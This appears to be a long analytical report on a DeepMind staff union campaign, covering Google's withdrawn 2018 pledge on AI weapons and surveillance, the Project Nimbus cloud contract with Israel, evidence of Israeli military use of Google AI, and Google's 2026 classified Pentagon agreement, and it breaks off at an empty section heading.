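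Hassabis and Manyika gave several reasons for the update. AI had become a general-purpose technology, as pervasive as mobile phones, and bodies such as the G7 had since published their own frameworks. There was also a global competition for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that would, among other things, support national security.

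This is a reasonable argument for working with democratic governments on defence, but the 2018 list already allowed a good deal of that work. To justify dropping the item on weapons, Google would have had to argue that democracies need AI weapons and that it should help make them. Many people hold that view, and Google could have defended it openly. The argument about democracy gives no reason to drop the item on surveillance, because a democracy that respects human rights should not need surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

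Hassabis told Axios that Western democratic values were under threat and that Google had a duty to help where it was uniquely able to. His examples were defences against cyber and biological attacks that use AI. Neither example required the change, because the 2018 Principles expressly permitted military work on cybersecurity and nothing in them would have prevented work on vaccines or detecting pathogens.

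His other argument was that capable models had become a commodity. An army that Google turned away could get a model from another supplier or download one for free, so refusing would achieve little. This argument has some force for ordinary tasks but is weaker for Google's best models, since Hassabis conceded to Perrigo that free models were not quite as good as the top proprietary ones. It also doesn't address the objection of employees who don't want to take part themselves, whatever other companies do.

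Others suspected a political motive. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the change came just weeks after Pichai attended Donald Trump's inauguration. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, speculated in an interview quoted by Turner that the company feared the administration would treat it badly if it refused to make weapons, but he admitted he had no inside information. A congressional letter to Pichai, published by Senator Markey's office (2025), described the change as an apparent reversal of "a key promise".

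DeepMind staff protested with the petition that the employee describes in the ZNetwork article. Its text does not seem to be public, and the article gives no exact number of signatures. Google has not restored the list, so the petition failed.

The same employee also complains that DeepMind's safety and responsibility team had no say. Since Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, the complaint must be that DeepMind's management bypassed its own specialists, not that Google's headquarters bypassed DeepMind. Google has not published an account of how it made the decision. Hassabis told Axios at the time that he was "very comfortable" with the company's committees and senior staff. In August 2026, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, Google was moving a 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into its global affairs department, which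 will not have reassured his critics.

### Three wordings and five cases

The CWU asks Google to restore "a scrapped commitment not to make AI weapons or surveillance tools". If this means restoring the original text, the qualifiers about principal purpose and accepted norms would return too. Nolan reports the request this way, including the reference to norms. Taken on its own, the CWU's phrase covers more kinds of tool because it has no qualifiers. But it also replaces "design or deploy" with "make", which could let Google supply a surveillance system that another company built.

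Weatherbed describes the broader demand as a clear commitment against weapons, technologies or contracts that harm or surveil people. The table shows how all three wordings apply to the same cases, with the CWU's phrase taken literally.

| Case | The 2018 pledge | The CWU's wording | The broader demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance software for an armed drone | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
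| A model that ranks targets | Ruled out if Google builds it for that purpose; doubtful if an army adapts a general model | Much the same | Ruled out |
| Face recognition for a police force | Depends on how the police use it | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Google's reported services to US immigration authorities | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Probably ruled out |
| Gemini drafting military paperwork | Allowed | Allowed | Open to argument |

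The pledge would clearly cover guidance software for an armed drone, because the software's only purpose is to bring a weapon to its target. Even without the pledge, Google may be reluctant to build such things. It entered a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, and its proposal was among those selected, but it withdrew on 11 February 2026. Turner quotes a Bloomberg report that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review, although Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing". Google's internal process can evidently still stop a project of this kind. With the pledge in force, employees could have objected before Google submitted a proposal.

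The 2018 pledge is harder to apply to a model that ranks possible targets by importance for an officer who approves each strike. If Google had built the model for that job, the pledge would surely apply. Google might argue that the officer's decision makes the software's contribution indirect, but a ranked list of targets has no use other than planning strikes. Now suppose that the officer's staff paste intelligence reports into Gemini and ask for the same list. Injuring people is neither the principal purpose of Gemini nor its main use. Whether the pledge applies then depends on what it means by "technology", which could be Gemini as a whole or the particular system that the army has assembled from it. Google would choose between these readings.

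Whether a use of face recognition breaks the 2018 pledge depends on what international norms permit. European law is a useful guide because it is among the strictest. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments*, the EU's AI Act treats face recognition on recorded footage as "high risk". Police may use it if they meet conditions such as human oversight and technical documentation. The Act bans most live face recognition by police in public places, with exceptions for serious cases. A practice allowed under these rules would be hard to describe as a violation of internationally accepted norms. Google could therefore have sold a European police force a tool for searching recorded footage without breaking the pledge, but not a system for tracking members of an ethnic minority.

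The pledge did not keep Google out of this market. *'Nice face of the devil'* (Breese, 2026) describes training materials, leaked in 2022, which show that Google was offering face detection and object tracking to Israeli government departments while the pledge was in force.

The CWU's wording would prevent all such sales to the police. The broader demand would too, but read literally it would also stop Google from selling home security cameras, and perhaps from tracking people's activity to show them advertisements, which is how it makes most of its money. The organisers can't mean that, so in negotiations they would have to say which surveillance they objected to, and might well end up with a qualifier like the one Google used in 2018. They used narrower terms when they spoke to Steinhorn for an article published in December, saying they wanted to be able to refuse work on technology that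 might let governments kill civilians indiscriminately or conduct surveillance.

#### Immigration enforcement and paperwork

Turner first came to oppose Google over its services to the US immigration authorities, which are not on the CWU's list of demands. In January 2026 officers of the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the immigration enforcement agency ICE, killed at least two people. Late that month the department published an inventory of its AI uses, which named Google as one of several suppliers of generative AI that "improve the operational efficiency" of its work. Turner emailed Pichai, Hassabis and the head of Google Cloud, urging them to end any such work for ICE, whether direct or through contractors, and received no reply. According to Turner, Google tells critics that immigration agents are merely using commercially available cloud services.

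That is a fairly good defence under the 2018 pledge. Cloud storage and office software are not weapons, and their purpose does not contravene human rights even if some of their users do. The defence would no longer hold if an agency were using Google's tools to search bulk data for people to detain, and "operational efficiency" is too vague to rule that out. Turner objects to Google serving ICE at all, however ordinary the product. Only the broader demand comes close to this position, because it covers contracts, but someone would still have to decide that the contract harms people.

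Administrative work for the military raises a similar problem. Quartz (2026) reported that by March 2026 Google had agreed to supply the Pentagon with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of several steps, for unclassified work. The 2018 pledge allowed such work, so restoring it would not stop it. Under the broader demand, staff could repeat the argument in the CWU's press statement that administrative help makes killing cheaper, but that argument also applies to anyone who sells an army email or desks. Employees who want to stop such work could use the simpler demand, which names the customers.

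Restoring the pledge would therefore have the least effect on the work that started the campaign. Google signed Project Nimbus three years after making the pledge, and by 2024 it was selling DeepMind's technology to armed forces. Employees complained that this broke the Principles. TIME was probably right that the Principles did not rule out military clients, although they may have ruled out particular uses by those clients.

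### General models and military uses

Most of the doubtful cases arise because Google trains Gemini for everybody, and a customer can then use it for war even if nobody at DeepMind worked on a weapon. The employee in ZNetwork acknowledges that modern models generalise easily beyond the setting they were trained in, whatever the engineers intended. Sofia Liguori, the research engineer who resigned in 2026, had been working on ways to send electricity through the national grid more efficiently, and she told Breese that this work now seemed like "building the nice face of the devil".

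One of Google's seven objectives in 2018 was to limit harmful uses of technologies that have many uses. Google would consider how easily someone could adapt a tool to a harmful purpose, whether the tool was unique or generally available, how large its effects would be, and whether Google was supplying a general-purpose tool or a custom one. Santa Clara University's *Google CEO* (2018) quotes the ethicist Irina Raicu, who responded by asking what responsibility a developer still has once its products are "released into the world".

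Google's factors suggest that the more general a product is, the less responsibility Google has for it. That makes sense for spreadsheets, and it was a tolerable rule when military AI mostly meant custom work like Maven's. It works much less well now that a single general model can read intelligence reports, interpret images and write code. As these models become more capable, armies need less custom work, so a rule that is lenient towards general tools covers less and less of what worries the staff. Google nevertheless kept the idea when it revised the Principles, saying in the announcement that it would consider whether a project needed "bespoke" research or relied on widely available technology.

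The usual reply is that a company can limit what it sells and how customers use it, as well as what it designs. The 2018 pledge did this in principle, since Google promised not to design or "deploy" the excluded applications. Google Cloud's acceptable use policy also forbade customers to use its products for violence that can cause death or injury. Anthropic insisted that the Pentagon should not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

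Turner drafted a detailed version of such limits and sent it to Hassabis on 1 April 2026. The 25-page draft included an oversight scheme and set two standards for government customers with coercive powers. The first barred the use of Google's AI in any system that selects and attacks targets without appropriate human control over each attack, even if Google supplied only one component. The second barred customers from using it to turn bulk data into profiles of people who were not already under investigation. The draft still allowed work on missile defence, logistics and research. Hassabis referred it to two senior policy staff, but Turner never received an assessment from them, and Google signed the Pentagon agreement at the end of the month.

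Under the first standard, the officer's staff could ask Gemini for a list of targets as long as a human kept proper control of each strike. Nobody would need to establish Gemini's principal purpose, which is an advantage over the 2018 wording. But the standard is more permissive than many in the campaign would like, because it allows Google's AI to help kill people.

The main difficulty with limits on use is enforcement. Several Google employees told TIME in 2024 that, for privacy reasons, the company sees little of what government customers do on its systems, so it might be unable to tell whether they were breaking its policy. On a classified network it would presumably see even less. Turner's draft would have a neutral auditor check compliance, and would require a customer that wants "all lawful use" to show Google the legal opinions it relies on. The customer would have to agree to both,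 and the Pentagon was demanding contracts with no such restrictions. When Anthropic held out, the Pentagon ordered the armed forces and defence contractors to stop using the company's products. Google could have insisted on limits, but it would have had to be willing to lose the contract.

Google could quickly republish the 2018 list, but its Pentagon agreement covers any lawful government purpose, including some that the list excluded, such as choosing whom to attack in a war. To restore the pledge, Google would have to renegotiate that agreement or interpret the pledge so narrowly that the two did not conflict. In the replies to the unions that reporters have quoted, Google discusses recognition but doesn't say whether it would consider either option.

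### Which standards are Google's own

John Chadfield of the CWU describes the campaign as holding Google to its own ethical standards. A natural objection is that Google dropped those standards on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. A company may change its policies, and Google had warned that it might. It promised in 2018 to adapt its approach as it learned, and a later edition of Google's *AI Principles* ended the list of excluded applications with "As our experience in this space deepens, this list may evolve."

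Deleting the whole list, though, goes further than adding or refining an item after experience. Google had also described the Principles as "concrete standards" that would govern its business decisions, and people took jobs at DeepMind partly because of such statements. They have a fair complaint that Google let them down. But that complaint is a reason for Google to make the promise again, while Chadfield's phrase suggests the stronger claim that Google is breaking a rule it still accepts.

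Hassabis himself has given this argument some support. He told Perrigo in April 2025 that "nothing's changed about our principles", because they had always required benefits to substantially outweigh the risk of harm. If that were so, staff could still cite the old standards. Turner replies that Hassabis cannot have removed the prohibitions and also have changed nothing. Turner is right about the document. The 2018 text contained the cost-benefit test, as Hassabis says, but it also contained three prohibitions that did not depend on that test. Turner adds that a promise to weigh each case isn't a principle, since nobody can violate it. That goes a little too far, because a company can break the promise by weighing a case carelessly or not at all.

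The current edition of Google's *AI Principles* commits the company to developing and deploying AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. It promises safeguards against harmful outcomes, and "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" in line with social responsibility and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), the Principles still guide expert reviews before product launches. However, selling an existing model to an army may not count as a launch, and the report does not explain how Google reviews such sales.

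Google's reference to international law is weaker than it used to be. In 2018 the company said it would not build technologies whose purpose was contrary to international law and human rights. Now it promises oversight and diligence that align with them, which commits it only to a procedure. The laws of war require armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights doubts that present AI models can reliably meet those requirements. If staff could show that an army was using Gemini in indiscriminate attacks, they could still fairly accuse Google of ignoring its present standards. But they would need evidence of what the army was doing, which neither they nor, in many cases, Google can obtain.

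That lack of information gives Chadfield a better argument. Turner asks how Google can weigh benefits against harms when it has agreed to any lawful use and will not learn what the uses are. Google could answer that it weighed the agreement as a whole, and that helping a democratic government defend itself is a large benefit. The test allows that answer, and Google itself judges whether it has met the test. But due diligence ordinarily means finding out what one is agreeing to, and it is hard to see how Google could have done much of that here. An employee can make this criticism using only the Principles in force today.

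DeepMind is also still a signatory to the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, and Hassabis repeated his opposition to such weapons in the same month that Google deleted its list of prohibitions. Turner argues that signatories who stayed after the Pentagon agreement should explain how it fits the pledge, admit that they no longer hold to the pledge, or resign. A union of DeepMind staff could quote the pledge to management and ask how the agreement fits it, but would have no such promise to quote against a targeting system in which an officer approves every strike.

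## An end to use by the Israeli military

The demand that Israel stop using Google's AI is aimed mainly at Project Nimbus, a contract that would probably continue even if Google restored its 2018 pledge. To meet the demand, Google would have to withdraw from the contract, which it has little ability to do, according to its internal documents.

### What Project Nimbus provides

Under Nimbus, Israeli public bodies rent storage, computing power and software from Google and Amazon. Israel's Finance Ministry ran the tender, worth 4 billion shekels (about $1.2 billion), and signed with both companies in spring 2021. The companies agreed to build data centres in Israel. Data Center Dynamics reported that the companies would serve Israel from Ireland, the Netherlands and Germany until these were ready.

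Pichai has described Nimbus as a request from the Finance Ministry, according to KQED. The request did come from there, but the ministry was buying for much of the state. It announced at the time that the contract would serve "the government, the defense establishment and others". Biddle (2024) reported in *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon* that the Defence Ministry and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) are both customers. The Israel Land Authority is a customer too. This civilian agency, which also allocates land in the occupied West Bank, would lose Google's AI only under the broader reading of the demand.

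Before Google signed the Project Nimbus contract, its lawyers, policy staff and outside consultants warned that customers such as Israel's Defence Ministry might use its cloud in ways linked to human rights violations, according to New York Times reporting carried by the Deccan Herald. One consultancy, Business for Social Responsibility, advised Google to withhold machine learning and AI from the Israeli military. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) describes the same internal assessment in detail, including its prediction that Google would have "very limited visibility" into what its customer was doing.

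### The terms on withdrawal

Israeli officials planned for boycotts from the beginning. The Times of Israel reported in 2021 that they expected the arrangement to guarantee service even if Google and Amazon came under pressure to leave. When reporters asked whether either company could shut the service down, a Finance Ministry lawyer, Zviel Ganz, replied, "According to the tender requirements, the answer is no." Ganz added that the companies could not deny service to particular government bodies either.

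In October 2025, +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian published an investigation based on leaked Finance Ministry documents, including a final version of the contract. According to the text republished by The Wire, Google and Amazon may not restrict Israel's use of their products, even if that use breaks their terms of service or the companies change their policies. A company that restricted Israel's use would face legal action and heavy financial penalties. Israel may use any service it likes, as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology.

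Google maintains that its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern Nimbus, but The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) reported that, according to an Israeli government overview of the contract, only an "adjusted" version of the terms applies. The Finance Ministry treats that version as confidential, and Google declined to tell the Guardian and its partners which of Israel's demands it had accepted. The full contract is still secret, but the lawyer's answer in 2021, the leaked documents and Google's own assessments are consistent on the main point.

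Meeting the campaign's demand would breach the contract under either reading. If Google left Israel entirely, it would break the ban on shutting down the service. Cutting off only the army is easier to defend in public, but it would break the ban on excluding particular bodies.

Google could leave anyway and pay the penalties. Nobody has published their size, so outsiders can't estimate the full cost. The lost revenue would be small for Google. Before bidding, it estimated that an Israeli data centre could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, including sales to private companies. That is an average of $660 million a year, or less than 0.2% of the more than $400 billion that Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in during 2025. Google would probably worry more that other governments might hesitate to move essential systems to a supplier that had once quit a government contract.

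Waiting for the Nimbus contract to end may not help. Its initial seven-year term should end in 2028, but a second internal report noted that Israel could extend the contract to as long as 23 years, with "limited ability for Google to walk away". If that period runs from the signing, the contract could last until 2044. Israel might choose to depend less on foreign suppliers before then. Its AI chief, Erez Askal, warned in November 2026 about the risks of relying on foreign AI companies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*.

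*How Silicon Valley became central to Israel's war on Palestinians* (2026), the Dominican Republic Post's reprint of an Al Jazeera article, described Nimbus as a current contract on 26 November. As of 5 December, there were no reports that Google had ended, narrowed or renegotiated it.

Google could take some smaller steps without breaking the reported terms. It could commission the independent audit that shareholders proposed in 2025, which would examine how the company checks whether customers in conflict zones use its products to harm human rights. Alphabet's board recommended voting against the proposal. Google could also say whether it takes part in a separate contract, code-named Natrolite, which covers Israel's classified work, according to Google's internal documents. It did not answer when The Intercept asked.

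### Evidence of military use

The evidence that Google's AI reached the Israeli military varies considerably in strength, and much of it concerns products that DeepMind did not build.

#### The training materials of 2022

Google's training materials show that Israeli officials could use Google Cloud's full range of AI tools, which could detect faces, track objects, sort images and supposedly judge people's emotions, according to The Intercept's *Documents Reveal Advanced AI Tools Google Is Selling to Israel* (2022). The materials gave the Defence Ministry as an example of an agency with its own training courses. Reporters found the materials on a publicly accessible website for Nimbus users, although they are often described as leaked.

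Cloud Vision was a ready-made system that Google had limited to detecting faces, so it could find a face in a photograph but not identify the person. AutoML let customers train their own models on their own data. An agency with labelled photographs could, in principle, have used it to build a tool that identified people. It could then have downloaded some of these models and run them offline, where Google could not see them.

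This is very good evidence that the tools were available to the Israeli government, but it does not show how the military used them. Most of the documents were standard lessons that Google also gave to cloud customers elsewhere.

#### Facial recognition in Gaza

In March 2024 the New York Times reported that Israeli military intelligence was using facial recognition in Gaza, and that the technology had wrongly identified some civilians as wanted Hamas members. According to The Jerusalem Post, officers uploaded a database of known people to Google Photos and used its search function to look for matches. They also used software from Corsight, an Israeli company, to pick out faces in crowds and drone footage.

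The report relies on Israeli security officials who were worried about the programme, and it is fairly strong evidence that the army used a Google product for surveillance. But Google Photos is an ordinary consumer service, and *Israel’s military reportedly used Google Photos to identify civilians in Gaza* (Engadget) notes that the army did not appear to be working with Google directly. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) cites the same reporting as evidence that the Defence Ministry used the Nimbus tools to identify Palestinians, which seems to confuse two products. Ending Nimbus would not stop an intelligence officer from opening a Google Photos account, although Google could close the account if it found out.

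In November 2026 the Guardian reported on a much larger project at Amazon, the other Nimbus supplier. Citing leaked documents and military sources, it said the IDF had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to Amazon's servers to use the company's facial recognition system. The report shows what an army can do with commercial cloud services, but it is not evidence about Google's.

#### Wider access after October 2023

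The New Arab's *Did Google sell AI tools to Israel's military after October 7?* (2025) recounts a January 2025 Washington Post report that Google employees had helped give Israel's military access to the company's latest AI from the first weeks of the Gaza war. In an internal document, one employee warned that Israel might turn to Amazon if Google did not approve the Defence Ministry's requests for more AI capacity. The Post also reported that in November 2024 an employee requested access to Gemini for the IDF, which wanted to build an AI assistant to process documents and audio.

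The military was thus asking Google for AI in wartime, and some Google staff were keen to provide it. That is hard to reconcile with the impression that Nimbus was mainly a civilian project. The military's purposes are less clear. An assistant that processes documents and audio could serve a personnel office or an intelligence unit, and the published summaries do not explain why the military wanted the extra capacity earlier in the war.

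#### Gemini and the drone footage

The most specific allegation comes from a former Google employee, who filed a complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in August 2025. According to The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026), the complaint includes internal documents about a July 2024 customer support request, in which someone with an IDF email address asked for help making Gemini more reliable at identifying drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers in aerial video. The requester's name matched that of an employee of CloudEx, an Israeli technology company that the complaint describes as an IDF contractor.

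Google's support staff made suggestions and ran tests. After several messages, the customer reported that the problem had resolved itself. The complaint alleges that, by giving this help, Google broke its promises on weapons and surveillance, which were still in force, and misled investors who had relied on those promises.

Google replied that it had answered a general question with standard help-desk information. The account spent less than "a couple hundred dollars" a month on AI products, which the company said "makes any meaningful usage of AI impossible". That claim is too strong. The Post notes that another Google service, which follows objects through video footage, charges 15 cents a minute after a free allowance of 1,000 minutes. At that price, $200 would pay for about 22 hours of footage on top of nearly 17 free hours. Gemini's prices are different, but a budget of this size could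 plainly cover a trial, though not the routine analysis of footage from a fleet of drones.

The DeepMind employee writing in ZNetwork says the whistleblower "confirmed" that the Israeli military was using Gemini to analyse drone footage. The documents show only that somebody with a military email address was trying to use Gemini for this purpose. Google has disputed the importance of the request but not its existence. The complaint connects the work to operations in Gaza without citing specific evidence, and nobody has shown that it led to an attack.

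#### What DeepMind built

Two of these four cases, the drone footage and the IDF's plan for an AI assistant, involve Gemini, which DeepMind develops. Google Photos and Cloud Vision are separate products. Google did not release Gemini until December 2023, so the military's requests in the first weeks of the war were presumably for older tools. The line between DeepMind's work and Google's other AI has become less clear since Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, whose research was the basis for AutoML. The distinction also matters less to the demand, which covers all of Google's AI. But a DeepMind researcher who says "our AI models" are helping the Israeli army is relying mostly on these requests for Gemini and on the reasonable assumption that a customer with access to all of Google's AI products will use its best model.

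Several Israeli security sources told +972 and its partners that the army had made extensive use of the infrastructure set up under Nimbus, including the data centres. In 2024 the same publications had quoted a commander in the army's computing unit, who credited the big technology companies' cloud and AI services with "very significant operational effectiveness" in Gaza. Neither statement separates Google's contribution from Amazon's, or the use of AI from the use of storage.

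### Administrative help

Google usually says publicly that the contract is not "directed at" highly sensitive, classified or military work connected with weapons or intelligence. In the press statement that accompanied the May letter, quoted by Computer Weekly, a DeepMind employee said leaders had "repeatedly" told staff that their work was used only for administrative purposes. There seems to be no public record of the leaders' exact words, so they may have put it more cautiously.

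In Google's carefully worded public answer, "directed at" describes what the company designed or sold the service for. The workers are complaining about what the customer does with it, so Google's answer and their complaint could both be right. In internal documents, Google expected Nimbus to carry unclassified work for the Defence Ministry and for Shin Bet, the domestic security agency. Israel's overview of the contract allows the government "any use" of any service in the catalogue.

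Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, was asked at a staff meeting in October 2024 how Nimbus fitted the AI Principles. He said that the contract concerned Google's public cloud rather than classified military information, and that the company's usual policies applied. The claim about usual policies conflicts with the evidence that Israel has its own adjusted terms.

Staff say they were assured that the military's use is purely administrative. That goes further than Google's public answer, and it is very hard to see how the company's leaders could know it to be true. Google predicted before signing that it would see little of its customer's activity, and an employee told The Intercept in 2022 that it had "no technical capacity to monitor what our customers are doing". The drone request was not administrative. Most of the army's use may still be routine, because armies do a lot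 of paperwork and Israel was expected to handle classified work under a separate contract. But that would support only a much weaker assurance, that the use is mostly administrative as far as Google can tell.

The workers reply that even administrative help makes the killing cheaper and faster. The point about cost is sound as far as it goes, because an army that saves money or staff on clerical work can use them elsewhere. Whether the help makes a war faster depends on the task, since quicker sorting of intelligence reports might bring an air strike forward but quicker payroll wouldn't.

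The word "administrative" is also ambiguous when applied to cloud services. Israeli intelligence used Microsoft's cloud to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls, and sources told reporters that the archive helped to guide deadly air strikes, but storing recordings could still be described as clerical work. The workers' argument is persuasive for administrative services like this that are part of the fighting, but much weaker for others, such as the army's holiday bookings.

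If Google left, Israel could probably quickly replace much of what it lost, since Amazon offers many of the same services under the same contract. Google's departure might therefore do little to slow the war, even if Israel lost access to Gemini.

Israel rejects the accusation of genocide in the workers' statement. Its government says it is fighting Hamas in self-defence after the attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people. It also says that it does not target civilians and that Hamas endangers them by operating among them. Numerous human rights organisations and a UN commission of inquiry have concluded that Israel committed genocide in Gaza. Israel called the commission's report false. Gaza's Health Ministry, which does not separate civilians from combatants in its count, has recorded more than 71,000 Palestinians killed. Someone could make the argument about administrative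 help without believing that Israel committed genocide, if they thought the war unlawful or far too destructive.

### What earlier protests achieved

Staff objected to the Nimbus contract from the start. In May 2021 more than 250 Google employees asked the company to end contracts with institutions that supported Israeli violations of Palestinian rights, including the IDF, but Google went ahead with Nimbus.

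The largest confrontation came in April 2024, when employees staged sit-ins at Google offices to demand that the company stop working with the Israeli government. Google did not change the contract. It fired more than 50 people, according to the group representing them. The group said some had not taken part in the sit-ins, while Google said everyone it dismissed had been involved in disrupting its offices.

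The letter from nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the staff according to TIME, followed in May. The signatories wrote that they were not taking a position on any particular conflict. They asked DeepMind's leaders to investigate whether armed forces and weapons manufacturers were using Google Cloud, to cut off military users' access to DeepMind's technology, and to create a new body to prevent such use in future. This was broader than the 2026 demand in that it covered every army, but it applied only to DeepMind's technology and would not have affected Israel's civilian ministries.

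Several signatories told TIME in August 2024 that they had received no meaningful response. The letter did not end any publicly known contract, and individual protests have not done so either. Sofia Liguori resigned, and an engineer who handed out leaflets at DeepMind's London offices has since brought a legal claim over losing his job, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

The successful protest against Project Maven in 2018 is a less useful precedent than it looks. Google declined to renew that contract but did not break it, according to Fortune's (2026) account of employees' declining influence. With Nimbus, Israel decides whether to extend the contract. The protesters of 2024 were therefore asking Google for a considerably larger concession than the Maven protesters had won, at a time when the company was more willing to dismiss them.

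### Microsoft's partial withdrawal in 2025

Microsoft has shown that a large technology company can withdraw some services from part of the Israeli military. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Israel was using Microsoft's cloud to store huge numbers of phone calls intercepted from Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft, whose employees had also been protesting, opened an inquiry. In September the company disabled some services for one unit in Israel's Defence Ministry because Microsoft's terms forbid the mass surveillance of civilians.

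The withdrawal was narrow, and Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli government and military, including work on cybersecurity. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that Israel planned to move the recordings to Amazon. Microsoft's action fell far short of the complete end to Israeli use that the DeepMind campaign demands, but it went much further than what Google's staff have obtained since 2021.

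Microsoft's decision was easier because it had detailed evidence that a particular unit had broken a particular rule. Google's critics have not produced such evidence on the same scale. Microsoft was also free to enforce the rule because its work for Israel came under contracts separate from Nimbus. It had lost the Nimbus tender, reportedly in part because Google and Amazon were willing to accept Israel's conditions.

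But Google's limited view of its customers' activity is not a complete excuse. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that the company's inquiry had found support for parts of the Guardian's report in its own business records, such as accounts, emails and internal documents, without looking at the Israeli military's stored data. Google has such records too, as the drone complaint shows. If CloudEx bought Gemini through an ordinary commercial account rather than through Nimbus, Google could investigate and, if the use broke its rules, close the account without affecting the main contract.

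## An end to use by the US military

The campaign wants the US military to stop using Google's AI altogether. Google signed its new agreement with the Pentagon eight days before the unions' letter, after hundreds of its employees had objected to such work. To meet the demand, Google would have to give up that agreement and the unclassified work that came before it.

### What Google signed

Google was already a Pentagon supplier. In December 2022 it won a share of a $9 billion cloud contract alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with several AI companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, The Jerusalem Post reported. That December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its staff, with Google's Gemini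 as the chatbot. In March 2026 Google added agents for office tasks such as summarising meeting notes and building budgets. The chatbot and the agents were for unclassified work only.

The agreement of April 2026 extended the military's use of Google's AI to classified networks. The two sides signed it on 27 April, according to a source quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The Information, a technology news site, reported the deal the next day, and a Pentagon official confirmed it. Google said it had amended its existing contract and would provide access through an API, which lets other software send requests to a model. The Pentagon and its contractors can therefore presumably build Gemini into their own systems, which Google's engineers may never see.

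On 1 May the Pentagon announced that it had such agreements with eight companies: Google, OpenAI, SpaceX (which now includes Elon Musk's xAI), Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle and a start-up called Reflection. Some reports count seven because Oracle joined later that day (Breaking Defense, 2026). According to *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, published by the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), the companies will supply AI for "lawful operational use" in warfighting, intelligence and office work. The military uses classified networks for many tasks, including mission planning and weapons targeting, so it can now use Gemini for much more than office work.

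### The reported clauses

The full contract is classified. What outsiders know of its wording comes mostly from The Information's report, which relied on an anonymous source.

The main clause lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". This rules out only what American law prohibits, and the law places few limits on some of the uses that worry the staff. No law prohibits the US military from using lethal autonomous weapons, as Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. A Pentagon directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Pentagon can change it. The Pentagon also regularly buys commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data, and it might be legal for an analyst to search them with Gemini.

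The contract apparently addresses both subjects. According to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, the two sides agreed that the military should not use Google's AI to conduct mass surveillance inside the United States or to run autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". If the quoted condition applies to surveillance as well as weapons, they have agreed only that someone should supervise the mass surveillance of Americans, which is a much weaker promise than not doing it.

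Reports have also described the statement as non-binding. The word "should" fits that description, since lawyers normally write "shall" or "must" to create an obligation. Another clause could give the statement more force, and nobody outside can rule that out without the rest of the contract, but the other reported terms make it unlikely. Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions, and Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* adds that the company must adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Safety filters are the one limit that could work on a network Google cannot see, since they affect how the model responds.

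#### A list of targets

Suppose an intelligence unit connects Gemini to drone footage and intercepted messages. The unit asks Gemini for a list of buildings that enemy forces are using, ranked by importance. An officer reads each entry and approves or rejects a strike.

The reported clauses would allow this. Choosing targets in a war is a lawful purpose if the armed forces follow the laws of war, and the weapon is not autonomous in the usual sense because a person decides on each attack. If the officer had to approve 80 strikes in an hour, or one every 45 seconds, someone could argue that the oversight was not "appropriate". But no reported term sets a minimum time or a standard of checking, and the Pentagon would be judging its own conduct. Google would have no veto even if it found out and disagreed. If Gemini refused to rank the buildings, the Pentagon could ask Google to change the settings.

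A deliberate attack on civilians is unlawful, so the agreement would not permit it, but it would be a war crime whatever Google's contract allowed. The statement on autonomous weapons would become relevant if the unit removed the officer and let the system attack by itself. Even then, the Pentagon could argue that a commander who had chosen the area, the hours and the type of target was exercising appropriate control. Google could complain that the Pentagon was ignoring an agreed statement, but it is unclear whether Google could do more.

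#### The war in Iran

The US military has confirmed that it uses "advanced AI tools" in its war with Iran and says that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. That description could fit either something very like the example or software that sorts supply requests.

It is also weak evidence about Google. The war was well under way before Google agreed to supply AI on classified networks. Anthropic's model, Claude, had been part of various military operations since 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). If a large language model helped to choose targets in the first weeks of the war, it was more likely Claude than Gemini. The military may have used Gemini since then, but there is no public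 evidence of how. In July Warren asked Hegseth whether the Pentagon used AI at any stage of target selection, and if so which tools. She also requested the full text of all eight agreements.

### The employees' open letter

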